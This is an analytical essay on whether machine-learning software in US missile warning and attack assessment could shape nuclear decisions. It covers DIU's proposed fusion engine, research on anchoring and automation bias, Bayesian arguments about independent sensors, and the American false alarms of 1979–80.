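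A confidence score from this software would also differ from the NORAD commander's confidence statement. People on the line can ask the commander why he is unsure. DIU's software would process intelligence reports as well as sensor data, so a single score could mix the sensor evidence with a guess about the other country's intentions. Peck reports an accuracy requirement but no calibration requirement.

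Companies had until 24 September to respond, and Agahi still described the project as a plan in November. Peck writes that DIU is aiming for an open-source system. If DIU meant that literally, outsiders might one day read the code, but the classified data used to train and tune it would presumably stay secret.

### Missile defence or attack assessment

Peck discusses the software in the context of missile defence, where operators with too few interceptors must decide quickly which missiles to shoot at. He names no command that would use it and does not mention national attack assessment. The five-second limit best suits missile defence, because seconds matter to a crew launching an interceptor. In the November 1979 false alarm, however, the officers needed nearly six minutes to declare the alarm false, and faster processing would have shortened only the part of that time that the computers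 used.

However, the two missions are hard to separate because they use the same tracks. The Senate Armed Services Committee noted that US Space Command, which took over the missile defence mission from STRATCOM in 2023, had also taken responsibility for the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses their data. STRATCOM remained responsible for the integrity of ITW/AA as a whole. Correll wrote in his answers that the two commands were working closely on the requirements of Golden Dome, the planned missile defence of the United States, "including Integrated Threat Warning Attack Assessment (ITW/AA)".

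Guillot commands both NORAD and US Northern Command, which leads the development of Golden Dome's operational requirements. If DIU's software entered service with Golden Dome, he would have an obvious reason to want its results at NORAD too.

A second DIU project could make such a connection easier. DIU wants a "common data fabric", software that lets separate ground systems exchange data directly. It would serve all 13 of the Space Force's mission deltas, the units that carry out its operations, presumably including the one responsible for missile warning. DIU argues that operators now have to coordinate by hand, which slows them down.

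Sharing of this kind carries a risk that isn't obvious from either project's purpose. In missile defence, as in theatre warning, commanders have reason to accept more false reports in return for speed, because wasting an interceptor on a false track is less serious than missing a missile that could destroy a city. If engineers set the software's thresholds for missile defence and NORAD later used the same alerts, NORAD would receive more false reports than its own standard allows. Engineers could set a different threshold for each user, but someone would first have to recognise the need.

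STRATCOM would be in a position to notice a machine-learned component in ITW/AA, because Correll promised oversight of the system that included "operational certification, system integration, comprehensive end-to-end testing". He did not explain how his staff would certify a component that learns its rules from data instead of following written ones.

### Prediction before launch

Everything so far concerns missiles already in flight, but some companies also offer to predict launches. Military planners call the period before a launch "left of launch" because it lies to the left of the launch on a timeline. They also use the term for measures that could stop a missile in that period, such as cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memorandum between the chiefs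 of the Army and Navy.

The New Republic warns that AI prediction could lead to pre-emptive strikes on another country's nuclear forces. Its main example is Rhombus Power, a company advised by the retired US general Stanley McChrystal. Rhombus has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform "for strategic decision making in defense and national security enterprises". That wording could cover nuclear planning but does not mention it. The magazine also cites a 2024 report in another publication that Rhombus tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. From this it infers that the work could have left-of-launch uses. The inference is plausible, but the client may want the data for something else.

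According to The New Republic, Rhombus's product Ambient made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. The magazine doubts whether that is good enough for decisions about nuclear war, but the figure means little unless we know what the company predicted. If a country tests missiles on 20 days a year, a forecaster who says "no launch" every morning will be right 95 per cent of the time but miss every launch. Predicting the dates of launches weeks ahead with 78 per cent accuracy, on the other hand, would be astonishing. The 7,000 wrong predictions, about 19 a day, could also be trivial or serious, depending on what they were about.

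Prediction may also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told Politico that they had helped de-escalate a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation. This is the company's account of its own success, but software that can identify such preparations should sometimes be able to rule them out.

A launch forecast could influence attack assessment without being connected to the warning system, by changing the commander's prior estimate of the probability of an attack. Suppose that satellite and radar reports are 1,000 times as likely during an attack as without one. If the prior probability of an attack is one in 10,000, the reports raise it to about 9 per cent. If a forecast has already persuaded the commander that the probability is one in 100, the same reports raise it to about 91 per cent.

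The commander would also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A forecast based on satellite observation of missile bases is not independent of a later warning from the same satellites, so multiplying the two as if they were independent would overstate the danger.

Other AI tools can enter by the same route. In spring 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear-weapons components and nearly led US forces to board it, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*.

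The table sorts the publicly reported systems and proposals by the step they would affect.

| Step | System or proposal | Public status, late 2026 | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | FORGE ground software | In use, according to its builder | Not confirmed |
| Detection | Search for faulty sensors | Proposed by Agahi | Yes |
| Identification and tracking | Northrop Grumman's false-track filter | In development in 2024; later status not public | Yes |
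| Tracking in orbit (a neighbouring mission) | Windu | In use, according to its maker | Described as AI |
| Fusion | Combatant Commander's Integrated Command and Control System | In use | Not confirmed |
| Fusion and summary for commanders | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | DIU requested proposals in September 2026 | Described as AI |
| Prediction before launch | Rhombus Power's platform | Under an Air Force contract, according to The New Republic | Described as AI |

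### What commanders have said

The commanders' main argument for AI is that it creates more time for decisions. General Glen VanHerck, Guillot's predecessor at NORAD, was making this argument by August 2021. Defense Daily's *AI/ML to Help Provide Advanced Warning to Decision Makers, VanHerck Says* reported that he wanted AI and machine learning to give senior leaders a range of options based on data from several sensors. In his farewell speech he went further and called faster processing with AI "the only way" to create more time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New NORTHCOM, NORAD Boss Pledges ‘Relentless’ Homeland Defense*. A president who didn't intend to launch under attack would also have more time, but a NORAD commander does not set that policy.

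STRATCOM's commanders have been less specific. General Anthony Cotton argued in late 2024 that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage", according to *ChatNC3*, a January 2025 Breaking Defense article. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee nine months later, Correll mentioned AI in connection with managing radio frequencies, but not in any of his replies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network that carries warning to the president and orders to the forces. He supported feeding the warning system data from "non-traditional" sensors, those outside the established ITW/AA network, and called this "mission critical". More sources would increase the demand for software that fuses their data, whether or not it uses machine learning.

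One obstacle to that plan, according to a Northrop Grumman business director who has an interest in the matter, is that agencies often do not want to share their sensors' raw data, partly because of classification (quoted in ISS Tracker's *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset*, 2026). This would hinder machine learning more than written rules, because developers need the raw readings as training examples.

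As commander, Correll has spoken about AI more often. At STRATCOM's annual symposium in August 2026, he listed both the integration of AI and autonomous systems and the modernization of NC3 among the Pentagon's current tasks, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. Listing them together does not mean that AI is going into NC3. In another speech that month, covered in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, he warned that adversaries may use AI to speed up targeting and cyberattacks, leaving less time for decisions and raising the risk of escalation.

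Other recent official activity is less closely related to attack assessment. In *NORAD, USNORTHCOM host talks with Air Combat Command*, U.S. Northern Command lists "the deployment of artificial intelligence" alongside air bases and the southern border as topics on the agenda when NORAD's staff met Air Combat Command in August 2026, but does not connect AI with missile warning. The Space Force opened an AI research programme at Stanford University in May 2026. Jamison (2026), in *Space Force to Advance Data-Driven Space Operations With Stanford-Based AI Accelerator*, reports that participants at the launch event discussed sensor fusion and shorter decision cycles, which is still far from putting a warning system into operation.

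Outside experts seem to disagree about how far the use of AI in nuclear operations has gone. Breaking Defense described nuclear command and control as "off-limits" to AI. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that such use is "clearly taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of AI, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, seems to take the opposite view in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He calls it "profoundly wrong" to summarize US policy as "no AI in NC3", and expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning and detection.

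Most of the disagreement is about words. McGuire would keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons but allow it in almost every earlier step. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, took a similar position in the debate that Breaking Defense covered, arguing that software should handle pattern recognition, classification and flight paths if it can do so faster. Both positions would allow AI in attack assessment. Scharre, her opponent, objected that there are no data from a nuclear war to train such software on, and that it could perform well for years in peacetime and then fail in a crisis unlike anything it had processed before.

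### Other nuclear states

The public commitments of the other nuclear powers concern who decides to use the weapons. According to a ChinaTalk interview, Britain and France in 2022 adopted versions of the American pledge to keep a human in the loop, and China made a simpler joint statement with the United States in 2024. None of these commitments reveals what software the country uses to evaluate a warning. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in the interview that how each military is integrating AI is a well-kept secret.

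Britain is a partial exception because it shares in the American system. One of its radars is at Fylingdales, and in 2011 STRATCOM listed a British space operations centre among the users of ITW/AA. If the United States added machine learning to its processing, British officers might receive the results whatever their government had decided about AI.

For Russia, commentators usually mention Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to transmit a retaliatory launch order after an attack had killed the leadership. Perimeter is an example of older automation, designed decades before modern machine learning, though it is often described as a forerunner of nuclear AI. Its age and purpose make it poor evidence of how Russian officers assess a warning today.

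### What secrecy conceals

Governments have good reasons to hide how their warning systems work. An enemy who knew the detection threshold could try to keep a launch's signal below it, and one who knew how a classifier had been trained could try to make a real attack look harmless or fake one. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the software is safe.

People without a clearance cannot find out whether the American system's fusion software contains a learned model, how often it has been wrong, or how many simulated attacks its developers used. The tests that STRATCOM requires before it certifies new software for ITW/AA are also not public. Contracts and requests for proposals can show what the Pentagon wanted, but classified programmes may have started earlier and gone further, and announced projects may end without producing anything that officers use.

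The most important missing detail is what the screens at the Pentagon and Offutt show. In 1980 the officers there could compare NORAD's analysis with data received directly from some of the sensors. If they still can, the output of a learned model at NORAD would be only one of several sources available to them. If both displays now draw on the same fused result, a second command post's agreement with NORAD would not be independent confirmation.

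## The argument that the machine's assessment would settle the outcome

The worry that several command posts may share one fused result belongs to a wider argument, which is that a machine's assessment could settle the outcome of the conferences even though people still formally make every decision. The argument has five steps:

1. The first assessment defines the question that everyone afterwards answers.
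2. People who join later see only its output and not the evidence behind it.
3. They have too little time to rebuild it.
4. Disagreeing with it is costly.
5. Their approval therefore adds little, and the later conferences ratify what the software concluded.

Several writers have made parts of this argument. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the warning system leaves a decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors" that a massive raid is under way. Garwin was describing satellites, radars and ordinary computers, so the worry is older than machine learning. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he nevertheless saw launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, decried it in the Washington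 Post.

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, applies the worry to neural networks. She says a key risk is that the software is wrong and the operators lack the time or information to challenge it.

### The stage that software would take over

In 2000 the engineering psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed describing automation by the stage of work it takes over. They distinguished four stages, which designers can automate to different degrees.

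| Stage | Example in missile warning |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Satellites and radars collect readings |
| Analysing information | Software and officers turn the readings into a count, a target area and a confidence statement |
| Selecting a decision | The president chooses whether to respond, and how |
| Acting | Crews carry out the order |

Attack assessment is part of the analysis stage, so a government could automate the whole analysis and still honor its pledge to keep a human in the loop for the last two stages.

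How much automating the analysis matters depends on how closely the decision follows from it. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Hruby and Miller (2021) judge AI tools that support decisions to be relatively low-risk and probably stabilizing, but automated retaliatory launch to be highly risky. Their ranking makes sense if leaders deliberate between receiving the analysis and choosing a response. If the choice follows almost automatically, automating the analysis also automates most of the decision. Strategic Air Command's old rule was to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack, which left very little to decide between the analysis and the action.

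The four stages are useful for describing automation but are a poor guide to what operators will do. In an exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often differ from what researchers observe in real work.

### Anchoring and framing

The claim that a first assessment defines the question draws on two lines of research by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) described anchoring, in which people often estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial value, and usually adjust it too little.

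In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who had received the number 10 and 45 per cent among those who had received 65, so more than a third of the difference between the two starting numbers carried over into the estimates. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

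Another of their experiments is closer to the work of a warning centre, because the participants produced the starting value themselves and had to hurry. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. An officer who extrapolates from the first few tracks of a large attack could underestimate it in the same way.

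However, a missile report carries information, unlike a number from a wheel, so an officer who moves his estimate towards a reliable report is reasoning correctly. Anchoring is an error only when he gives the report more weight than it deserves. To detect that error, researchers have to give people real evidence and vary or track the order in which it arrives. The simulation in *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration* did something like this. Participants received seven cues about an enemy threat, one after another, and gave the early ones more weight. In a changing situation, the later cues should if anything get more weight, because the oldest are the most likely to be out of date. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite similar research showing that jurors form an early version of events, although courts advise them to wait for all the evidence, and that their final verdicts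 tend to match that version.

Later information can outweigh earlier information. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes research with officers who operate the Patriot air defence system, working alone and in teams of two. The officers could reach different conclusions from the same items depending on the order in which they received them. They favoured the latest item unless they could explain it away, in which case they relied on the earlier information.

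If a warning radar detects nothing in the first minutes of a suspected attack, people can easily explain this away, because the missiles may not yet have risen above the radar's horizon. This becomes much harder later, when the radar should be detecting a hundred missiles. A first assessment would therefore influence people most early in the flight, before radar data can contradict it.

Framing, in Tversky and Kahneman's original sense, concerns choices more than estimates. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, an average of 200 saved. 72 per cent chose the certain programme when the wording gave the number of people saved, but most people preferred the gamble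 when the same programmes were described by the number who would die.

This result applies more to the president's choice than to the assessment. A summary of how many missiles the United States will lose by waiting could make a risky response more attractive than a summary of how many will survive would, even if both rest on the same estimate. The effect does not depend on whether an officer or a computer wrote the summary.

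### What later participants see

Sankaran sees an advantage in NORAD filtering the evidence before it reaches senior people, because this spares them information overload in a crisis. A president could do little with 200 separate tracks, but a person who receives only the filtered result loses most of the ways to notice a mistake in it.

Later participants can at least question NORAD's commander, but if he relies on a learned model, he might have no good answer. According to Hruby and Miller, even engineers may be unable to determine why a neural network arrived at its parameters.

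Senior people also bring knowledge that sensor software lacks. One may have heard that morning about a planned foreign missile test, or just spoken to the other government. This knowledge changes the prior odds of an attack, and a conference can use it without examining any tracks. The claim that later participants have only the machine's output is therefore exaggerated. It would be closer to the truth if the software also processed intelligence reports, as DIU wants its new engine to do.

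### The time needed for a challenge

Sankaran puts a missile's flight time at between eight and 35 minutes, depending on its path. Officers could not recalculate 200 tracks by hand even in 35 minutes, but they can reject an assessment without rebuilding it. Learning that a working radar shows nothing where the missiles should be may be enough to dismiss a report of a massive attack. Even so, officers took six minutes to reject the false alarm of November 1979, which is about a sixth of the longest flight time but three quarters of the shortest.

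An error in the size of an attack would take longer to find than a false report of an attack. Suppose an enemy has launched 20 missiles and the software reports 200. The satellites and radars have all detected something, so no single telephone call can refute the report. Somebody would have to examine how the software grouped the detections into tracks. Yet the difference between 20 and 200 could decide whether a president waits. The shortage of time is therefore a stronger reason to worry that the software will mischaracterize a real attack than that it will report a false one.

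### The cost of disagreeing

If an officer dismisses a warning that proves correct, the country may lose its bombers and silo missiles. If he accepts one that proves false, the blame also falls on the software and everyone else on the line. An officer who thought mainly about blame would therefore tend to accept the warning.

Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, adds two psychological reasons. People often put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and he reports that something similar can happen when people share monitoring with a machine. He also expects military staff to begin treating capable AI tools as authorities and to follow them even when other information suggests otherwise. The second reason is partly an analogy, because Johnson bases it on research in which people harmed others on an authority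 figure's orders, and an officer evaluating a report is under no order to find it true. Experiments on automation bias test the tendency more directly.

The record of American duty officers suggests that they once risked little by disagreeing with the machine's assessment at the lowest level of conference. None of their missile display conferences in 1979 concerned a real attack, so an officer who found no threat that year was giving the usual answer and was always right.

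Suppose a learned filter removed nine out of ten false reports and kept all the real ones. Any remaining report would be evidence ten times as strong as before, so officers should trust it more. But they would also get a tenth as much practice at rejecting reports, and anyone who objected would be contradicting a system with a better record. It would be hard to tell whether their trust had grown by the right amount.

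### How much an approval adds

US policy allows the launch of silo-based missiles after "multiple, independent sensors" have detected an attack, according to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. A calculation shows how much the sensors' independence matters. The numbers are illustrative because nobody outside the warning system knows the true ones.

Suppose each of two sensors reports 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false report on one in every 1,000 occasions when there is no attack. A report is then 990 times likelier when there is an attack (0.99 divided by 0.001). In a crisis, let the odds of an attack before any report be 1 to 1,000. To find the odds afterwards, multiply by the strength of each report:

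two independent reports: (1/1,000) × 990 × 990 = about 980 to 1, or 99.9 per cent

one report, repeated: (1/1,000) × 990 = about 1 to 1, or 50 per cent

The second line applies when both reports come from one shared error, such as a fault in a computer that processed both. The second report then adds nothing to the first. The screen may show two sensors reporting an attack whether or not the reports are independent, but anyone who wrongly assumes they are will be almost certain of an attack when the evidence warrants only an even chance.

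If the prior odds of an attack in peacetime are 1 to 1,000,000, two independent reports raise the probability to about 50 per cent, and the same report repeated raises it to about 0.1 per cent.

Two sensors can be more or less independent. The table shows the warranted probability of an attack for different chances that the second sensor will repeat a false report from the first.

| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false report | Probability of an attack in a crisis | Probability of an attack in peacetime |
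|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.0% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.7% | 1.0% |
| Always (a copy) | 50% | 0.1% |

In peacetime, even a 1 per cent chance of a repeated error removes most of the value of the second sensor. Sensors that rely on different physics can still share errors if one program interprets the data from both. For example, the program might treat a doubtful radar detection as real because it lies near a track from the satellite.

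Suppose all the members of a conference read one fused assessment, and the fusion software produces a false attack report on one in every 10,000 occasions, whatever the sensors detect. An attack report can then be at most about 10,000 times likelier when there is an attack than when there is none. That gives a probability of attack of at most about 91 per cent in a crisis and about 1 per cent in peacetime. Adding a third or fourth sensor barely changes these figures, because it does not reduce errors in the fusion software.

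Officers at four command posts read the result and concur. The same arithmetic gives the value of each approval:

strength of an approval = chance that the officer approves when the attack is real ÷ chance that he approves when the assessment is false

An officer who approves everything has a strength of 1, and even four such officers add nothing. An officer who approves every assessment of a real attack but rejects nine in ten false ones has a strength of 10, and his approval raises the crisis figure from about 91 per cent to about 99. A second officer adds nothing more if he would catch the same errors by the same means, but he might add a great deal if he has a different source of evidence.

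Ratification, in these terms, is an approval with a strength close to 1. Lack of evidence, lack of time and the drawbacks of disagreeing could each lower the strength towards 1, though perhaps only part of the way. Finding out how far they lower it requires observation.

### The case for automation

Supporters of automation can accept this arithmetic, because it also shows the value of better software. If a sensor's false reports fell from one in 1,000 occasions to one in 10,000, a single report in a crisis would warrant a probability of about 91 per cent instead of 50. There would also be fewer false alarms to mislead a conference. If software could prevent most of them, the country might be safer even if officers became somewhat worse at catching the rest.

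The supporters' second argument, which NORAD's commanders also make, is that faster processing leaves more time for decisions. Breaking Defense reported that Mineiro made the same argument in her debate with Scharre. Messmer worries about errors going unchallenged, but agrees that faster analysis could give leaders time to de-escalate.

Software can reduce the time staff spend handling information, but not the time a missile takes to come into a radar's view. Breaking Defense describes operations centres where officers still type in data by hand or read it out over secure telephones, and each step also allows mistakes. Leaders might use the extra minutes to ask questions, or the conference might meet earlier, with less evidence from the radars.

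People also get tired, and missile warning operators spend almost all their time waiting for something that has never happened. Hruby and Miller say that software following written rules can outperform human operators because it works consistently and without a break. They see machine learning as most useful where nobody can describe analytically how the data relate to the result, which may be true of a faint plume. Even Johnson, who expects AI in strategic decisions to be destabilizing, says it could correct for group-think, skewed judgments of risk and other human weaknesses.

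A human report also influences how a conference interprets an attack. An officer who announces "forty missiles, bound for the silos" anchors his listeners as firmly as a computer would, and he may be frightened or eager to agree with his superior. Since anchoring already occurs without software, the fair comparison is between a machine's first report and a person's. The machine has some advantages. Engineers can make it give a range instead of a single number, or list the explanations it rejected, and it will do so every time.

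Sankaran goes further and proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence of a false alarm when everyone fears an attack. He would train it on past false alerts and system failures. There are few such examples, and many come from equipment that the military has since replaced, but the proposal shows that software need not push a conference towards believing that an attack is real.

A human first report still differs from a machine's in two ways. The listeners can question an officer about his reasons. Officers at different command posts also make different mistakes, so a disagreement between them can reveal an error, whereas copies of one model that receive the same data will all make the same mistake at once. The supporters' case depends on the model being wrong so rarely that neither difference would matter much.

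### Would the software fail in a new situation?

Critics reply that nobody could know how often the model would be wrong in a real crisis. In the January 2025 debate, Scharre said, "Humans can flexibly respond to novel conditions, and AI can't." He pointed to self-driving cars, which have driven into concrete barriers and fire trucks despite having plenty of real data to learn from. Hruby and Miller had earlier described the same weakness as brittle failure, which occurs when a system meets a situation its training did not cover. They noted that developers would have to simulate failures of the early warning system because there have been so few.

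As a general statement about AI, Scharre's claim is now hard to defend. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and even the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model had scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With this harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With another harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 per cent. With that second harness and the highest reasoning effort, the model needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

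The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one the benchmark supports. Even a system with that score adapts to a good deal of novelty.

The result doesn't settle the matter for missile warning, though. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games have a narrow scope, deterministic rules and fixed goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. There are other differences:

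- A player can make a move, observe the result and revise its idea of the rules. Warning software can't launch a second missile to test its interpretation of the first.
- The games do not try to deceive the player. An enemy might, and Hruby and Miller warn that attackers can corrupt a model's training data or design inputs that make it misclassify an object.
- The model could take many turns to work out each game. DIU wants results within five seconds.
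- GPT-6 Astra is a large general-purpose model. A classifier of infrared signals might be a much smaller program trained for one task, and the success of one is poor evidence about the other.

Scharre's comparison also assumes that people would do well. No officer has ever assessed a real nuclear attack, so human performance in that situation is as untested as the software's. Developers could get more relevant evidence by withholding every recorded flight of some missile types from a classifier's training, then checking whether it flags those flights as unfamiliar or mislabels them with a high score. They could also show the same flights to trained officers. Such a test would cover new missiles but could not reproduce a new political crisis, the kind of novelty that worries Scharre most.

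### What the evidence should show

The argument would be of little use if its supporters could count any outcome in its favour. If it is right, several things should be true of past incidents and of experiments:

- In recorded false alarms, the people who caught the error should mostly have had evidence that did not pass through the faulty part of the system. Repeated catches by people who had only the summary, and simply found it implausible, would count against the argument.
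- People who receive a wrong machine assessment first should make more errors than people who examine the evidence first. If the order makes no difference, the first assessment doesn't define the question.
- A wrong assessment from a machine should mislead people more than the same assessment from a human officer. If both mislead them equally, the danger lies in any early summary, and keeping machine learning out would not remove it.
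- Additional reviewers who read the same output should catch few additional errors, while reviewers with their own sensor data should catch many.
- Extra time should help people who have evidence to examine. If it also helps those who have only the output, shortage of time matters more than the missing evidence.

The most direct test of the argument is to compare how often people approve correct assessments with how often they approve false ones. The overall approval rate would prove nothing, since people who work with accurate software ought to approve nearly everything it produces. If they approve 98 per cent of the correct assessments and 95 per cent of the false ones, they are only ratifying the machine's assessments. The argument fails for those people and that system if they approve the same share of correct assessments but only 10 per cent of the false ones.

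## American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Between October 1979 and June 1980, American officers went as far as convening a threat assessment conference in response to each of four false alarms. Declassified memoranda and a Senate report describe who doubted each alarm, how quickly and why. These accounts can be used to test a prediction from the previous section that the people who catch an error mostly have evidence that did not pass through the faulty part of the system.

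### How often the officers conferred

From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months, and no missile attack conference at any time. If each of the four began with a report of a possible threat, about one in 37 such reports led to a threat assessment conference, the second level. Routine conferences nearly tripled, from about four a day in 1979 to about 12 a day in the first half of 1980. The senators do not explain the increase.

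Every routine conference followed a sensor detection or a change in a sensor's position or settings. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that faults in computers and communications equipment might also send out false data two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no records of such faults before June 1980. The estimate looks low, because computers or communications links passed on false or simulated data as if they were real six times between November 1979 and June 1980.

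Since none of these reports concerned a real attack, the figures cannot show how well the officers would have recognised one.

Under late-1970s procedures, a threat assessment conference became a missile attack conference as soon as NORAD judged with medium or high confidence that there was an attack. NORAD's stated confidence therefore largely determined whether the president joined.

### A single radar, October 1979

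At about four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center brought William Odom into a threat assessment conference. Odom was the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles (about 280 kilometres) off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memorandum he wrote that day, Odom (1979) called it a "very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system" and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left.

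NORAD may have meant something narrower than Odom feared. It reported its confidence in the system, meaning the sensors and links (sensor validity), separately from its assessment of whether an attack was under way (attack validity). Someone listening by telephone could easily mistake a statement about the system for a statement about an attack.

According to Odom, the Deputy Director for Operations at the Pentagon should technically have called another conference, NUCFLASH, which was for accidental or unexplained launches and would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Software that applied the rule as written would have called all three men. Odom thought he could have put the president on the line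 instantly, but that the president would have had only uncertain data to act on. His memorandum mentions no movement of aircraft.

The cause is less certain than Hart and Goldwater suggest in their one-line entry, which attributes the alarm to a rocket body close to falling out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, Odom told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that investigators had found no malfunction and now thought a falling Soviet object less likely. The radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles, and Odom thought the cause might never be known. The senators wrote a year later and may have had the results of a longer investigation, but they give no evidence for their explanation. It is at least plausible, because a few weeks before the alarm the radar at Cavalier had tracked a real falling object and reported that, too, with high confidence.

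### The simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared as a real one on NORAD's missile warning displays, and the system automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The memorandum from Brown that Odom forwarded reports more than 200 submarine missiles on the display. A headline from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, gives a total of 1,400 ballistic missiles.

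This false attack was coherent because someone had designed it to test the warning system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright 2015) describes a display with the signs of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The warning also appeared outside NORAD, so it did not look like a local fault. Brown acknowledged that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false.

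Within 60 seconds, officials at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received data directly from some of the sensors, noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally but had detected none of the missiles shown on NORAD's display. NORAD staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute, and the threat assessment conference formally rejected the alarm in just under six minutes.

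Some forces had already moved. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Accounts conflict about what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's account is more credible, even though he wanted to reassure the president, because he wrote it within two weeks of the event, with the commands' own reports available to him, and admitted other mistakes in the same memorandum. Later writers may have confused this incident with the one in June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

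Sources conflict more seriously about what NORAD itself believed. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the 1,400 missiles appeared that an "Attack Was Underway". Brown's timing implies that the conference had already rejected the alarm by then. But the Archive also recounts that when Senator Hart questioned NORAD's briefers in December 1979, they told him that NORAD officials had seen "a very high probability" almost from the outset that the warning was false.

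The two timings may start from different moments, or one section of NORAD may have reported an attack while another doubted it. Brown and the briefers agree with each other, but both had reasons to present NORAD as steady, so it is uncertain what NORAD concluded in those minutes. There is stronger evidence that officers at the other two posts doubted the display almost at once. If NORAD did believe the attack was real, those officers' direct sensor data mattered even more, because the command responsible for the assessment had got it wrong.

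The usual explanation, that somebody loaded the wrong training tape, is unproven. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not replicate the precise failure. He left open whether human error, computer error or both caused it.

### The telephone call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a member of Brzezinski's staff who later became director of the CIA, and is quoted by the National Security Archive. At three in the morning, Odom woke Brzezinski with a call to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked Odom to confirm the launch and the targets, and to make sure that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called back to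 report 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979. Several details fit 3 June 1980 better. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, and the number on one display rose from 200 to 2,020, close to the figures in the story. The Archive also reports that Odom followed that night's conference, which he called "eerie". Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and either man could have combined two incidents.

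The date of Brzezinski's call also affects another dispute, over whether top officials were told of the November alarm. In a message to Carter after that alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev cited reports that neither the president nor the defense secretary had been told of it. The edition of Odom published in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* quotes the passage. Press accounts had also described the warning as not urgent enough to notify top officials. Those accounts were misleading about how high the warning went if Brzezinski received the call in November, but they may have been accurate if it came in June.

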